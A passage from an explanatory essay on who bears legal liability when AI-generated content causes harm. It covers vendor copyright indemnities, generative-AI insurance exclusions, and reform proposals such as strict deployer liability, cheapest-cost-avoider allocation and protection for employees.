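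Copyright indemnities instead protect the customer. In 2023 Microsoft, Google, OpenAI and others promised to defend business customers against claims that AI outputs infringed copyright. To qualify, customers typically had to leave the safety filters on, have the right to use whatever they fed into the system, and avoid using outputs they knew or should have known were likely to infringe. Some promises also excluded claims arising from the customer's own changes. An editor who reworks a draft may therefore gain a copyright in the edits while weakening the firm's indemnity for the result. These indemnities generally do not extend to defamation, so they would not cover the accountant's loss.

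Insurance may not pay her either. An ordinary American business policy often covers libel as "personal and advertising injury", though usually not for publishing companies, which buy separate media cover. In January 2026 Verisk, which writes standard wording for American insurers, introduced optional clauses that exclude harm arising from generative AI, including one limited to personal and advertising injury. A shop might not learn that its policy contains this clause until a competitor makes a claim over a defamatory AI-written advertisement. Reed Smith advises companies in Europe to check their policies against the new directive, particularly for data loss and psychological injury.

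An insurance exclusion hurts the injured person most when the defendant is small. Even if several defendants are jointly liable for $100,000, the injured person will recover little if none of them has insurance or money.

### Proposals for reform

One proposal is to make deployers strictly liable for harm from the AI systems they use. Schneier takes a slightly weaker position, that the law should treat AI agents as agents of whoever deploys them. Under strict liability, deployers would gain no legal advantage by replacing staff with software, and the accountant would not have to argue about what the editor should have checked.

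The best objection to strict liability for deployers is that it could punish them for becoming safer. Suppose radiologists at a hospital miss 200 cancers a year, 20 of them through carelessness, and switching to AI cuts the misses to 150. Under negligence law, the hospital owed compensation for 20. Under strict liability for AI errors, it could owe compensation for 150. A legislature could avoid this by making hospitals pay for every missed cancer, whether a radiologist or an AI read the scan, but that would be a far bigger change than a rule about AI. Strict liability for deployers also does nothing to improve the model unless deployers can recover what they pay from the developer, which the contract may prevent.

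Another approach, proposed by the legal scholar Guido Calabresi in 1970, is to place the cost of accidents on whoever can avoid them most cheaply. In the example, the supplier might retrain its scorer for $50,000, or $500 for each of 100 newsrooms, which would lower the risk of a false top draft from 27.6% to 2%. Checking 20 risky items a day at $10 each would cost a single newsroom $73,000 a year. The supplier can therefore avoid most of the risk more cheaply.

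But retraining does not remove the last 2%, and only the newsroom can check the source, so the party better placed to prevent the error changes partway through the same problem. A rule that put the whole loss on the supplier would give the newsroom less reason to check. Courts would also have to estimate costs that shift with every new model, which would delay the accountant's compensation. The idea is more useful to a legislature writing general rules, or to companies negotiating a contract, than to a judge deciding a case about one false story.

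The third proposal would protect people who had no real choice. In a 1957 English case, *Lister v Romford Ice*, a lorry driver reversed into his father at work. The employer's insurer paid the father and then recovered the money from the son. Insurers later agreed to stop bringing most such claims, but an employee's protection should not depend on that agreement. Some laws already go further. California generally requires employers to cover losses that employees suffer in doing their jobs, and a 2024 British law gives the person in the driving seat immunity from many driving offences while an authorised self-driving feature is in control. The immunity ends once the car has signalled the person to take over and the time allowed for doing so has passed.

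A similar rule for AI outputs could protect an employee whose choice was only nominal by moving the employee's share of the loss to the deployer. The accountant would receive the same compensation. A serious objection is that the person closest to the harm would have less reason to be careful, and almost any employee can claim to have been rushed. It would be better to make the deployer prove that the choice was real, since it holds the records of workloads and access that an employee would need to prove otherwise, and to exclude anyone who knew the output was false. The rule would not help someone like the freelancer who compiled the list of invented books, because he set up his own process and could have searched for the titles.
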